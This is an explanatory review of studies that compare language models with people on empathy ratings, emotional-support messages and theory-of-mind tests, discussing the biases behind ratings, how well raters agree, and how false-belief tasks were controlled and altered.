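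In the best-known early comparison, John Ayers and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT answer questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified physicians answer the public. Health professionals then compared its answers with the physicians' without knowing who had written which. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports that the professionals preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6 percent of 585 comparisons and rated its answers more empathetic.

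The physicians had written their answers for a public forum, not to be compared on empathy, and the chatbot's answers were significantly longer. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) used a harder test. The researchers wrote ten short first-person accounts, five of good experiences and five of bad ones. For the first two experiments, ten online workers replied to all ten accounts, and seven members of the research team picked the five best responders. For the last two, five trained volunteers from a Toronto crisis line wrote the replies. GPT-4 Turbo answered each account five times, and the researchers used every answer.

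556 people read pairs of replies, one written by a human and one by GPT-4 Turbo, and rated both for compassion on a five-point scale. GPT-4 Turbo's replies were rated more compassionate in all four experiments. In the first, they averaged 4.08, while the selected workers' replies averaged 3.50. The model's lead over the crisis responders was 0.83 points when readers did not know who had written each reply, and 0.38 when they did. The lead was larger for bad experiences than for good ones.

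The crisis responders were experts, but the crisis line had trained them for a slightly different task, helping people over the telephone, where they can ask questions and use their voices. In a supplementary comparison, readers rated the selected online workers as no less compassionate than the crisis responders, which suggests that the training did not help much with one-off written replies. Because there were only five crisis responders, the ratings from the 247 readers in the third experiment give a precise average for those five people's messages, but not for crisis responders in general.

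### Rating a reply and choosing one

Wenger and colleagues asked whether people want the empathic replies they rate so highly. Participants imagined themselves in a situation, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. They then chose between two decks of cards marked "HUMAN" and "AI", received a reply that really came from the chosen source, and rated it on seven-point scales. ChatGPT-4o wrote the AI replies in the first two studies, and GPT-4 Turbo in the third.

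| Study | Participants | Human writers | Chose the human deck | AI lead in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 online workers | Five student assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 196 students | Five student assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 3 | 195 students | Selected online workers and crisis responders | 62.1% | 0.18 |

People more often choose a human reply, yet rate AI replies higher when they do choose them, a pattern Wenger and colleagues call the "AI empathy choice paradox." In a fourth study, 148 people described six situations from their own lives and chose a human or AI source for each. A person or ChatGPT-4o then wrote replies to some of these situations. *Do people want empathy from AI?* (Springer Nature Communities), the researchers' own summary, reports the same paradox for imagined and real situations.

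The drop to 0.18 in the third study is the most useful number for judging the models. The researchers had replaced their assistants' replies with better human replies collected by Ovsyannikova and colleagues, and most of the AI lead disappeared. Better human writing may not explain the whole drop, because the AI replies also came from that earlier work, and half of the new situations were happy ones, where the models' lead tends to be smaller. But if a lead depends heavily on which human replies are used for comparison, we can learn little from it about the model itself.

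Participants rated only the replies they had chosen, which weakens the comparison between sources because it was not randomised. Someone who picks the AI deck only when a situation seems to suit a machine will rate AI under favourable conditions, and 13 people in the third study never rated an AI reply. Even so, the choices show that people want something from empathy that a quality rating doesn't measure. In Penn State's *Why do people prefer human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher?* (2026), Daryl Cameron suggests that this may be a connection with someone who knows them and chooses to be with them.

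### Replies that make people feel better

The University of Manchester's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* (2026) announced five studies, done with Durham University and published in the journal *Emotion*, that also measured how people felt after reading a message. The 1,233 participants dealt with everyday events, such as missing out on a promotion or coming home to an untidy shared house. The researchers compared messages from ChatGPT 4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro with messages from human writers, and did not tell participants the source.

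The results differed by emotion, which a single average would not have shown. In situations involving anger or fear, participants found the AI messages more supportive than the human ones and felt more positive after reading them. In sad situations, AI and human messages worked equally well.

*A Digital Shoulder to Cry On*, apparently the preprint, covers 972 participants. The first 279 took part in an analysis of how people and models comfort others, which found that the models' strategies were largely similar to the human ones. Another 309 took part in the comparison of the messages' effects. The remaining experiments, with 196 and 188 people, tried to find out why the AI messages worked better, and their results bear directly on what a high rating means.

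### What can raise a rating

**Length.** Ayers and colleagues compared answers of very different lengths, and Ovsyannikova and colleagues report no adjustment for length in their main article. Wenger and colleagues gave their writers no word limit. The best evidence on length comes from Gueorguieva and colleagues, who collected replies to 101 Reddit posts from three models and from people with a background in psychology. The human replies averaged 234 words and GPT-4 Turbo's were equally long, while Llama 3.1's averaged 147 words and Qwen 2.5's 166. All three models still received higher empathy ratings (4.14 to 4.20, against 3.71 for people). Length cannot explain the models' whole lead, although it may well explain part of it in Ayers and colleagues' medical study.

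**Formula.** Gueorguieva and colleagues also labelled each phrase in the replies with one of ten tactics, such as validation ("You're not overreacting") or paraphrasing. They then wrote the order of tactics as a pattern of letters. The usual opening of a model's reply is:

X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+

X is an expression of emotion, P paraphrasing, V validation, E encouragement, A advice and I information. A question mark means the tactic is optional, and a plus sign means the bracketed tactics can repeat in any order. A typical reply expresses sympathy, restates the problem, calls the feelings understandable and then offers suggestions. Longer versions of the pattern matched 83 to 90 percent of model replies but only 40 percent of human ones. On a second set of posts, with newer models and with popular Reddit comments as the human replies, they matched 60 to 83 percent of model replies and 6 percent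 of human ones.

A model can earn high ratings by following a formula, without adapting the structure of its reply to the person. Someone who rates a few replies is unlikely to notice this, but someone who confides in a chatbot every week will see the same formula repeatedly. Using a formula doesn't prove that the writer understood nothing, since people also follow conventions when they write condolence letters.

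Gueorguieva and colleagues did not test whether the formula causes the high ratings. The Manchester and Durham researchers tested one part of it, validation, and found that adding or removing it made no difference to how helpful a message was. An earlier version of *A Digital Shoulder to Cry On* reports that emotional improvement was associated with how supportive a message seemed, not with validation. Specific suggestions, such as a breathing technique or steps for rethinking the event, improved people's feelings whether a person or a model had written them. This benefit is real, but a breathing exercise can calm an angry person even if its author doesn't know why they are angry.

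**Effort.** Each of the five assistants in the Penn State studies wrote 40 replies to imaginary people, and their later replies were probably less careful than their first. In the second study, readers rated the AI replies 0.78 points higher for effort than the assistants' on a five-point scale. Replies that seemed to take more effort also seemed more empathetic. Joshua Wenger told Penn State that it is unclear what people meant by these ratings, since a model does not exert itself emotionally. They may have been judging how detailed the text was.

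Ovsyannikova and colleagues selected good writers, which raises quality but doesn't show how hard anyone tried. Paying people for better work tests the role of effort more directly. *Skill but not Effort Drive GPT Overperformance over Humans*, a project with 3,740 participants, did this in a study of reframing, which means helping someone see an upsetting event in a less upsetting way. The researchers attributed GPT-4's lead to skill, which counts against the idea that people lost only because they didn't try hard enough, at least for reframing.

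Skill at expressing empathy is different from empathy itself. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) describes a "silent empathy effect", in which people feel empathy but fail to put it into words. Ratings of text will underestimate these people's empathy, and may overestimate the empathy of writers who express it without feeling it.

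Ayers and colleagues hid from readers whether a person or a model wrote each reply, Wenger and colleagues always revealed it, and Ovsyannikova and colleagues ran two experiments that randomly assigned readers to one condition or the other. Revealing the source cut the model's lead by more than half in both experiments, from 0.65 to 0.27 against selected workers and from 0.83 to 0.38 against crisis responders. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of such work, also reports that readers prefer the models' language but rate a text lower when they think a machine wrote it. In the Manchester and Durham studies, many participants guessed the source correctly, and this did not seem to reduce the benefit.

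Labeling a reply as human or AI affects ratings of some kinds of empathy more than others. Harvard D3, a Harvard institute, describes an experiment with AI messages that stressed different components of empathy. Readers rated messages that expressed cognitive empathy almost the same whether they thought a person or an AI had written them. They rated messages about sharing the person's feelings or wanting to help higher when they thought a person had written them. This is reasonable, because a reader can check from the text whether the writer has understood the problem, but not whether the writer cares. Readers who don't know the source may therefore rate a model higher on "compassion" than they would if they knew it was an AI.

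### How far raters agree

Most of these ratings came from people without training in emotional support. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) tested how closely such raters agree with experts, and whether a model agrees more closely. The study used 200 text conversations in which one party shared a problem and a person offered support. Three experts, paid online workers and three models answered 21 questions about the conversations, drawn from four questionnaires, some existing and some new.

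The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The version used here gives partial credit when two ratings are close, such as a 4 and a 5. Across the 21 questions, the median kappa was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between the experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.33 between the experts and the online workers.

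Kumar and colleagues compared Gemini with the median of the three experts' answers, which is a steadier target than any one expert's answers, so the 0.60 does not make Gemini a better judge than an expert. The online workers were compared with the same median and did much worse. They also gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In 48 percent of the conversations where experts thought a supporter had dismissed someone's feelings, at least one worker saw validation or understanding.

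The experts agreed well with each other on whether a reply explored the other person's feelings (median kappa 0.76) or gave practical advice (0.77). The question closest to cognitive empathy, whether a reply communicated an understanding of the person's experiences and feelings, was among those they answered least reliably, with a median kappa of 0.29.

Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026), issued when the work appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that February, describes the models as almost as good as human experts at this task. This is true for the typical question, but not for every one. On whether a supporter dismissed the person's emotions, Gemini's agreement with the experts was 0.17, compared with 0.35 to 0.51 between pairs of experts. People wrote all of the support in the study, so it doesn't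 show that a model can judge the polished, formulaic replies of other models equally well.

It is also unclear whether experts are the right standard. For six of the nine questions that support-seekers had answered about the replies they received, the online workers came closer to the seekers' ratings (a median of 0.33) than the experts did (0.11). Kumar and colleagues suspect that politeness inflated both the seekers' and the workers' ratings. A person's own answer about whether they felt understood still deserves more weight than an expert's. But a reply that feels supportive may not leave the person better off, and Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) warn in *When Support Escalates Distress* that it may also intensify distress.

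### Models as judges

Human raters are slow and expensive, so several benchmarks use a model to grade other models. Samuel Paech's EQ-Bench (2023) tested models on tasks such as judging the intensity of emotions. EQ-Bench 3 (2025) has a model role-play multi-turn scenarios, such as a relationship quarrel or a workplace mediation, and another model judges its performance.

The FACET benchmark, presented in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026), uses a similar method, partly inspired by EQ-Bench. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads two replies to the same message without seeing which models wrote them. It applies criteria that psychologists wrote, picks a winner and marks the margin with one to five plus signs. It then judges the pair again in the opposite order, since model judges tend to favour whichever reply comes first. A rating system turns thousands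 of these results into one score per model.

Lv and colleagues call these numbers Elo ratings, after the system for ranking chess players. In standard Elo, the expected score of player A against player B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

FACET uses a related system, TrueSkill, and gives big wins more weight, so the standard Elo formula does not fit its ratings well. In English, GPT-5 is rated 130 points below Doubao Seed 1.6, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance. Under standard Elo, GPT-5 would be expected to win about 32 percent of the time, but it won only 8.7 percent, excluding draws. The ratings also only compare the models with each other. No person took part in the contest, so even the top rating cannot show that a model comforts people better than a human would.

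A judge's preferences matter as much as its consistency. GPT-5 agreed slightly more overall with three psychological experts (a kappa of 0.67, against 0.64 for Gemini), but Lv and colleagues chose Gemini because its agreement was more even and it judged naturalness better. They instructed it to penalize English replies of more than 300 words, stock phrases and lists of generic advice. Gueorguieva and colleagues' readers, however, gave high ratings to highly formulaic replies, and the Manchester and Durham participants felt better after reading step-by-step suggestions. A reply that did well with those readers could therefore score badly on FACET.

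Gemini was also one of the nine contestants. It finished seventh in English, so there is no obvious sign that it favoured itself. However, hiding the names would not stop a model from preferring its own style.

### Nine models with two kinds of score

FACET allows a check of convergent validity because the nine models also answered 300 questions with fixed answers, such as which of 62 emotions a person feels or which response suits an awkward social situation. If accuracy on these questions and dialogue ratings reflect the same ability, models with higher accuracy should also receive higher ratings.

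The table gives the English averages. The last column is the squared difference between a model's two ranks.

| Model | Accuracy | Rank | Dialogue rating | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.4% | 1 | 1041 | 7 | 36 |
| GPT-5 | 53.8% | 2 | 949 | 8 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.4% | 3 | 1079 | 6 | 9 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 49.7% | 4 | 1080 | 5 | 1 |
| Grok 4 | 47.1% | 5 | 1089 | 4 | 1 |
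| Kimi K2 | 46.9% | 6 | 1263 | 1 | 25 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 44.0% | 7 | 1164 | 2 | 25 |
| GLM-4.5 | 43.7% | 8 | 1150 | 3 | 25 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.8% | 9 | 891 | 9 | 0 |

Spearman's correlation compares ranks instead of raw scores, which suits ratings whose units mean little. It runs from −1, when one order is the reverse of the other, to 1, when the orders are identical. The squared differences add up to 158, so for nine models:

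ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 158) / (9 × 80) ≈ −0.32

The more accurate models tended to get lower dialogue ratings, but nine models are too few to establish a real relationship. With so few models, a rank correlation must be at least about 0.70 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual level. If accuracy and ratings were unrelated, a correlation as far from zero as the observed one would still occur about 40 percent of the time. The approximate 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.8 to 0.45, which is consistent with anything from a strong negative relationship to a moderate positive one.

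The correlation also depends heavily on one model, Qwen3, which came last on both measures. Without it, the correlation is −0.88, whereas leaving out any other single model gives a result between −0.21 and −0.29. Reporting −0.88 as the true figure would be unjustified, because the only reason to exclude Qwen3 is that it doesn't fit the pattern. The Chinese averages give −0.30, but this is weak confirmation because they come from the same models, judge and underlying items.

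The data make a strong positive correlation unlikely, at least among models like these, so a developer cannot assume that a model with a high accuracy score will also get high ratings for its replies. Lv and colleagues conclude that models' emotional intelligence is fragmented, with knowledge of emotions separate from skill in conversation. That may be right, but two tests can also disagree because one of them is a poor measure.

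Both measures are open to doubt. In one accuracy item, a bride asks the best man whether he has noticed anything unusual, and he has seen the groom behave promiscuously. The official answer is to advise her to postpone the wedding if she still has significant doubts, while suggesting that she talk to the groom counts as wrong. On the dialogue measure, GPT-5 came second of nine in English for helping users manage their emotions but last for sounding natural. Its low average may therefore reflect its style more than its grasp of other people's feelings.

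Testing more models would make the estimate of the correlation more precise. Researchers would need about 30 models to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. To find out why the two scores disagree, they would also have to hold the length and format of the replies constant and have both a model and the people receiving the replies judge them.

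## Checking passes on false-belief and other theory-of-mind tests

False-belief stories avoid one difficulty with emotional-intelligence tests and empathy ratings, because hardly anyone disputes the correct answer. Sally will look for her marble in the basket where she left it, because she didn't see it moved. A model that answers "basket" may have kept track of what Sally saw, but it may also have recalled a published story or tend to name the place the object has left. Three well-known studies reported that language models pass theory-of-mind tests, and each used controls to rule out some shortcuts. Their models date from 2023 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but the controls still help in interpreting newer results.

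### Sixteen correct answers for one point

In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023), Kosinski gave models 40 false-belief stories and reported that a January 2022 version of GPT-3 solved 70 percent of them, about as many as six-year-olds do. Kosinski then rewrote the stories at the reviewers' request and added controls. Under the rules of the final version, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (*PNAS*, 2024), the same model solved 5 percent.

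In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn with a label that says "chocolate". She reads the label but does not look inside. The model completes one sentence about what Sam sees when she opens the bag and another about what she tells a friend she has found. The correct answers are "popcorn" and "chocolate". Both words appear equally often in the story, so the model cannot choose between them by counting.

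Three control stories each change one detail so that Sam's belief becomes true. Sam looks into the bag, the label is correct, or a cousin phones to tell her what the bag contains. In the stories about an object that is moved, the character sees the move, hears about it, or comes back to find the object where it was. Kosinski also reversed the original story and its three controls, in Sam's case by swapping popcorn and chocolate. That makes eight stories with two questions each, and a model had to answer all 16 correctly to get credit for one task.

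Someone who guessed between the two words would get all 16 answers right once in 65,536 attempts (2¹⁶). A program that assumes characters are always wrong would pass the false-belief story and its reversal but fail the six true-belief stories.

| Model | First version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 davinci-002 (January 2022) | 70% | 5% |
| GPT-3 davinci-003 (November 2022) | 90% | 20% |
| ChatGPT-3.5-turbo (March 2023) | – | 20% |
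| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 95% | 75% |

Smaller and older models solved none of the tasks. Davinci-003 solved 24 of the 40 revised tasks without the true-belief stories and only eight with them. GPT-4 did better on the container stories (90 percent) than on the change-of-place stories (60 percent).

Kosinski compares GPT-4's 75 percent with the performance of six-year-olds reported in a review of 178 studies. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, since studies of children rarely require 16 correct answers for one point. If a model's mistakes were random, it would have to answer about 98 percent of questions correctly to solve 75 percent of the tasks (0.982¹⁶ ≈ 0.75), and about 90 percent to solve 20 percent of the tasks. These figures are rough because mistakes probably cluster in the harder stories.

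Scores on the two types of story correlated at 0.98 across the 11 models, which Kosinski takes as a sign that one ability, such as detecting false beliefs, explains performance on both. But most models scored at or near zero on both types, and GPT-4 did well on both. Any general improvement in language skill would produce much the same correlation.

A research assistant wrote the original stories in August 2021, and the models' training data ended before September 2021, so the models are unlikely to have memorized them. They could still have learned the general pattern. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, suspect that developers trained newer models on such tasks, because the scores jumped suddenly. They offer no direct evidence, but they propose testing whether a model reports false beliefs where there are none, for example when the container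 is transparent, as a model trained on these tasks should. The psychologist Tomer Ullman had already made davinci-003 fail with changes of this kind. Kosinski replied that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks, and that a model may fail because it does not understand transparency.

The controls rule out crude shortcuts. If a model's answers follow a pattern that correctly reflects whether Sam looked, was told or read an accurate label, the model is already close to tracking beliefs within these stories. How far that pattern holds beyond them is still disputed, and testing more stories with the same structure cannot settle it.

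### Five tests and 1,907 people

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) used a wider set of tests: false-belief stories, the Hinting Task, the Strange Stories, and tests of recognizing irony and faux pas (accidentally offensive remarks). GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B, an open model from Meta, each took every test 15 times, each time in a new chat.

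| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Near-perfect, like people | Near-perfect, like people | Near-perfect, like people |
| Irony | Above people | Below | Below |
| Hinting | Above people | No clear difference | Below |
| Strange Stories | Above people | No clear difference | Below |
| Faux pas | Below people | Far below | Above |

The researchers also wrote new items for the four publicly available tests. GPT-4 did about as well on these as on the published items, which is evidence against simple recall.

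Only 250 of the 1,907 participants took the five tests, about 50 for each. Another 757 read altered false-belief stories, and 900 took part in a follow-up on faux pas. The researchers also counted 15 chats with one model as 15 separate test-takers, the same mistake that inflated the results for emotional-intelligence tests. GPT-4's lead over people was only just significant on irony and hinting (p = 0.040 for both), so those two results are weak. Its lead on the Strange Stories was clearer. According to IEEE Spectrum, the researchers were careful not to say that the models have theory of mind.

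### Why LLaMA2 beat people at faux pas and GPT-4 did not

Oddly, the weakest model overall got the best score on the faux pas test. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains. Her friend Lisa visits, calls them horrible and hopes Jill will replace them. After some easier questions, the test asks whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. Strachan and colleagues scored this last question, and the correct answer is "no" in every story.

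GPT-4 recognized that Jill would be hurt, but when asked what Lisa knew, it usually replied that the story did not make this clear. That is literally true, although most people assume that a friend who knew would have kept quiet. The scoring rule counted "unclear" as wrong. Only two of the 349 responses stated that the speaker did know.

GPT-4 may have failed to infer that Lisa didn't know. Or it may have treated this as possible but no more likely than the alternative, or as the most likely explanation but still not committed to it. To find out, the researchers asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know. GPT-4 then answered correctly every time, which suggests that it had made the inference earlier but not committed to it.

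In this version, as in the original test, the correct answer never changes, so a program that always answers that the speaker didn't know gets full marks without using the story. The researchers therefore wrote six new stories in three versions each. In one version the remark suggested that the speaker didn't know, in another it suggested that the speaker did, and in the third it gave no hint either way. The table shows how three idealized ways of answering would score.

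| Way of answering | Original question | "More likely" question | Speaker evidently knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "didn't know" | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Always "can't tell" | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Follows the story, but commits only when asked what is likelier | 0% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4 came closest to the last row. Like people, it answered "knew" more often when the remark implied knowledge and "didn't know" more often when it implied ignorance. It was unsure in 42 of 90 responses to the neutral stories, compared with 17 of 90 when the remark implied knowledge and 6 of 90 when it implied ignorance.

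LLaMA2 was closer to the first row. Its answers did not differ significantly between the neutral stories and those in which the speaker evidently knew. That alone is weak evidence of a bias, because the data only slightly favoured "no difference" over a difference. But LLaMA2 also reported an inappropriate remark in every story, including those that had none, whereas GPT-4 did so in 15 percent of neutral stories and people in 19 percent. LLaMA2 did attribute ignorance to the speaker more often when the remark suggested it, so its answers depended partly on the stories. Its lead over people on the original test is still very little evidence of understanding.

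Strachan and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 didn't commit to an answer because its training discouraged it from inventing facts, but they did not test this. The "more likely" question includes the right answer as one of two options, so choosing correctly doesn't show that GPT-4 would have reached that answer unaided.

Instructions may also affect scores. Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 in November 2023, after writing prompts to stop it from offering several possible answers. It came close to human accuracy on an adult version of the faux pas test, although across their tests it used words such as "maybe" in up to 42 percent of responses. This version includes ten control stories without a faux pas, but all 60 points come from the ten stories that have one, so someone who saw a faux pas in every story would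 lose no points for it.

### Beliefs about beliefs about beliefs

Adults can also follow nested mental states, as in "Anna thinks that Ben wants Carla to believe the story". The number of mental states is called the order. For *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street and colleagues (2026) wrote seven short stories with true-or-false statements from the second to the sixth order, and equally long statements about plain facts. They tested the models in 2023 and early 2024.

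GPT-4 judged 88.6 percent of the mental-state statements correctly, compared with 90.4 percent for people. Google's Flan-PaLM scored 84.3 percent and GPT-3.5 scored 52.5 percent. Google's LaMDA answered "true" to every statement and scored exactly 50 percent, because half of the statements were false. Always giving the same answer therefore scores no better than chance on this test, unlike on the original faux pas test.

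Each of 29,259 people in Britain judged one statement, and the researchers took the majority verdict on each statement as the human answer. If 70 percent of people judged each statement correctly, the majority would score 100 percent, so the human baseline is probably higher than a typical adult's score. This makes GPT-4's result more impressive.

The abstract also reports that GPT-4 outscored adults at the sixth order, 93 percent to 82 percent. The difference was not statistically significant. There were 14 sixth-order statements, each presented under four conditions, and GPT-4's lead of 52 correct answers to 46 is equivalent to one and a half statements. At the fifth order, adults led by 98 percent to 82 percent, a statistically significant difference.

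### Models from 2025

De Haan and colleagues provide the closest comparison with newer models. They tested four reasoning models (GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini) on Sally–Anne stories, Strange Stories and the Imposing Memory test, on which Street and colleagues based their stories. Every model got full marks on the ordinary Sally–Anne stories. When the question was what one character thought another believed, only Grok-3-mini made a mistake. GPT-5 answered all the Strange Stories correctly. Claude answered all the Imposing Memory questions correctly, but scored 92 percent with its reasoning switched off.

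Some of the few mistakes were debatable. In one story, a boy is cleaning a kitchen when a bag of flour bursts over everything. His father walks in and remarks on how clean it is. The correct answer is that the father is being sarcastic. Claude and Grok-3-mini considered sarcasm but answered that he hadn't noticed the flour yet.

These results are too close to perfect to distinguish the newer models well, and they do not replace the earlier studies, because De Haan and colleagues included no faux pas test and did not use Kosinski's 16-question scoring. Their Sally–Anne stories all share one structure, so a model could pass by always naming the object's original location. The models sometimes wrote, while reasoning, that they were looking at a classic false-belief test. De Haan and colleagues doubt that such recognition explains the results, because the models also did well on other kinds of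 test. But those are established psychological tests too, and the same models still failed some altered stories.

Games make recall less useful, because the right move depends on the opponent. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had people and models play an employee who chooses in each round whether to work or shirk. A computer program played the employer, choosing whether to inspect and adapting to what the player seemed to expect. GPT-5's average payoff over 150 rounds was 26.6, not significantly different from that of 67 people. GPT-4.1 (18.5), DeepSeek (18.0) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (14.2) earned less than people. GPT-5 also outperformed people at a version of rock-paper-scissors with opponents of varying sophistication.

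GPT-4.1's payoff rose to 27.8, level with people's, when it was prompted to predict the employer's choice before making its own. As with GPT-4 and faux pas, changing the request greatly improved performance. But Gemini's payoff also rose, from 14.2 to 22.4, although its predictions were right significantly less than half the time, so a higher payoff does not prove that a model has understood its opponent better. Groups that switched more often between working and shirking tended to earn more, and a player can switch often without understanding the opponent.

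### How much word statistics can explain

Language models learn which words tend to appear together, and some correct answers may come from such associations alone. Two studies examined this with the same 192 short passages, in which one character puts an object in a start location and another moves it to an end location. There are 12 stories with 16 versions each, covering every combination of four choices:

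- The first character sees the move, or is away.
- The last sentence says where the character "thinks" the object is, or where the character goes to look for it.
- The passage mentions the start location first, or the end location.
- The passage mentions the start location most recently, or the end location.

Each location appears twice in every passage, so a preference for the latest or most frequent word gains nothing. The researchers stop the passage before its final word and compare the probabilities that the model gives to the two locations:

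log odds = log P(start) − log P(end)

A positive result counts as choosing the start location, which is correct only if the character missed the move.

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In 14 of them, the log odds depended reliably on whether the character had seen the move. The models were right 56.4 percent of the time on average, and the best were right 74.5 percent of the time, compared with 82.7 percent for 613 people who each read one passage. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points with each tenfold increase in model size.

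These figures give a rough idea of how much of the human effect the models reproduce. The effect is how much more often the start location is chosen when the character missed the move than when the character saw it. With equal numbers of both kinds of passage, it follows from the accuracy:

effect = 2 × accuracy − 1

This gives 0.65 for people, 0.49 for the best models (about three-quarters of the human effect) and 0.13 for the average model (about a fifth). Trott and colleagues also checked whether the models' probabilities could account for people's answers. For all 41 models, knowing whether the character had seen the move still improved predictions of those answers.

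Word statistics explained the effect of "thinks" much better. Both people and models chose the start location more often after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the", and the size of the effect in people was almost exactly in the middle of the models' range. A likely reason is that speakers tend to say "John thinks" when John may be wrong and "John knows" when he is right. A model can learn this association from text without following who saw what.

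Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) tested 17 open-weight models in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* and found that the word "thinks" raises scores on false-belief passages and lowers them on true-belief passages. Their results for three sizes of OLMo 2, at the end of its main training on text, show why both scores are needed. The last column is the effect defined above, which here equals the sum of the two scores minus 1.

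| Model size and wording | False belief correct | True belief correct | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, "thinks" | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 7B, action verb | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| 13B, "thinks" | 0.94 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 13B, action verb | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 32B, "thinks" | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| 32B, action verb | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.58 |

When the passages use "thinks", the 13B model scores 94 percent on false belief, but it also wrongly chooses the start location in 81 percent of the passages where the character watched the move. With an action verb, its false-belief score falls to 54 percent, but its answers depend much more on what the character saw. Someone who looked only at the false-belief scores would wrongly conclude that the model is better at taking account of what the character saw when the verb is "thinks".

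Kouwenhoven and colleagues confirmed that OLMo's public training data does not contain the 192 passages. They also tested whether the wording causes the shift. In a 7B version of OLMo 2, they measured how the internal activity differed between passages with "thinks" and matching passages with an action verb, then added this difference to the model's activity while it processed passages with an action verb. The model became more accurate on false beliefs and less accurate on true ones, as it does when the passages contain "thinks".

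Across the 17 models, training to follow instructions reduced the influence of the wording, while training to reason increased it. The increase may not apply to reasoning models in normal use, because the method measures the probability of the next word before the model can write out its reasoning.

Neither study included the leading commercial models, so the three-quarters figure is not a limit on what a model can learn from text. Kouwenhoven and colleagues point out that sensitivity to "thinks" does not prove that a model cannot reason about beliefs, since the association may help or interfere with such reasoning. This sensitivity cannot explain GPT-4's score of 75 percent in Kosinski's study. The standard questions there ask where a character will look or what she tells a friend, without using "thinks", and a model that favoured false beliefs would have failed the true-belief stories.

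## Altering the tasks to see whether the score holds

A model that solves the standard false-belief stories may have followed what each character saw, or it may have learned how such stories usually turn out. Researchers try to tell these apart with perturbations, which are small changes to a test item where people can easily see whether the right answer changes. If a model keeps giving the old answer after the facts have changed, it probably wasn't relying on those facts. Many of the best-known failures involve models from 2022 to 2024, and newer models get most of the same changes right.

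### A transparent bag of popcorn

In Kosinski's story about Sam and the bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", Sam cannot see what is in the bag. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, removed that detail and added the sentence "The bag is made of transparent plastic, so you can see what is inside." Sam still reads the label but can now see the popcorn.

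For the standard bag, Kosinski measured the probability that GPT-3.5, then the best model in his study, assigned to each word as the end of a sentence. Ullman did the same for the transparent bag.

| Sentence to complete | Standard bag | Transparent bag |
|---|---|---|
| Sam believes the bag is full of … | chocolate 99%, popcorn 0% | chocolate 95%, popcorn 0% |
| Sam is delighted to have found the bag. She loves eating … | chocolate 82%, popcorn 14% | chocolate 36%, popcorn 58% |

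The right answer changes from chocolate to popcorn in both rows, but GPT-3.5 changed its answer only in the second. Ullman had originally reported a failure in the second row too, but traced it to an extra space before one of the sentences, which led GPT-3.5 to favor chocolate by 53 percent to 39. A double space would not change a human reader's answer, so this accident is some evidence that the model's answers were unstable.

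Seven other changes gave similar results. In one, Sam cannot read; in another, a friend she trusts has told her what the bag holds; in a third, she filled the bag and wrote the label herself. The other four alter a story in which John puts a cat in a basket and Mark moves it to a box while John is out. Ullman made the containers transparent, put the cat on top of them instead of inside, had Mark phone John about the move, or asked where Mark thinks the cat is. Each time, GPT-3.5 gave the standard answer to the question about belief, with a probability between 87 and 99 percent.

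Ullman argued that a few failures matter even when dozens of successes keep the average high, and he used multiplication as an example. If a program answers 100 problems like 5 × 5 correctly and then fails completely on 213 × 261, it would be silly to credit it with 99 percent success at multiplication, because a general method works for any numbers. The failure suggests that the program had memorized the easy answers. Ullman concluded that GPT-3.5 probably had nothing like theory of mind, and that researchers should start by presuming that a model lacks it, since people are quick to see minds where there are none.

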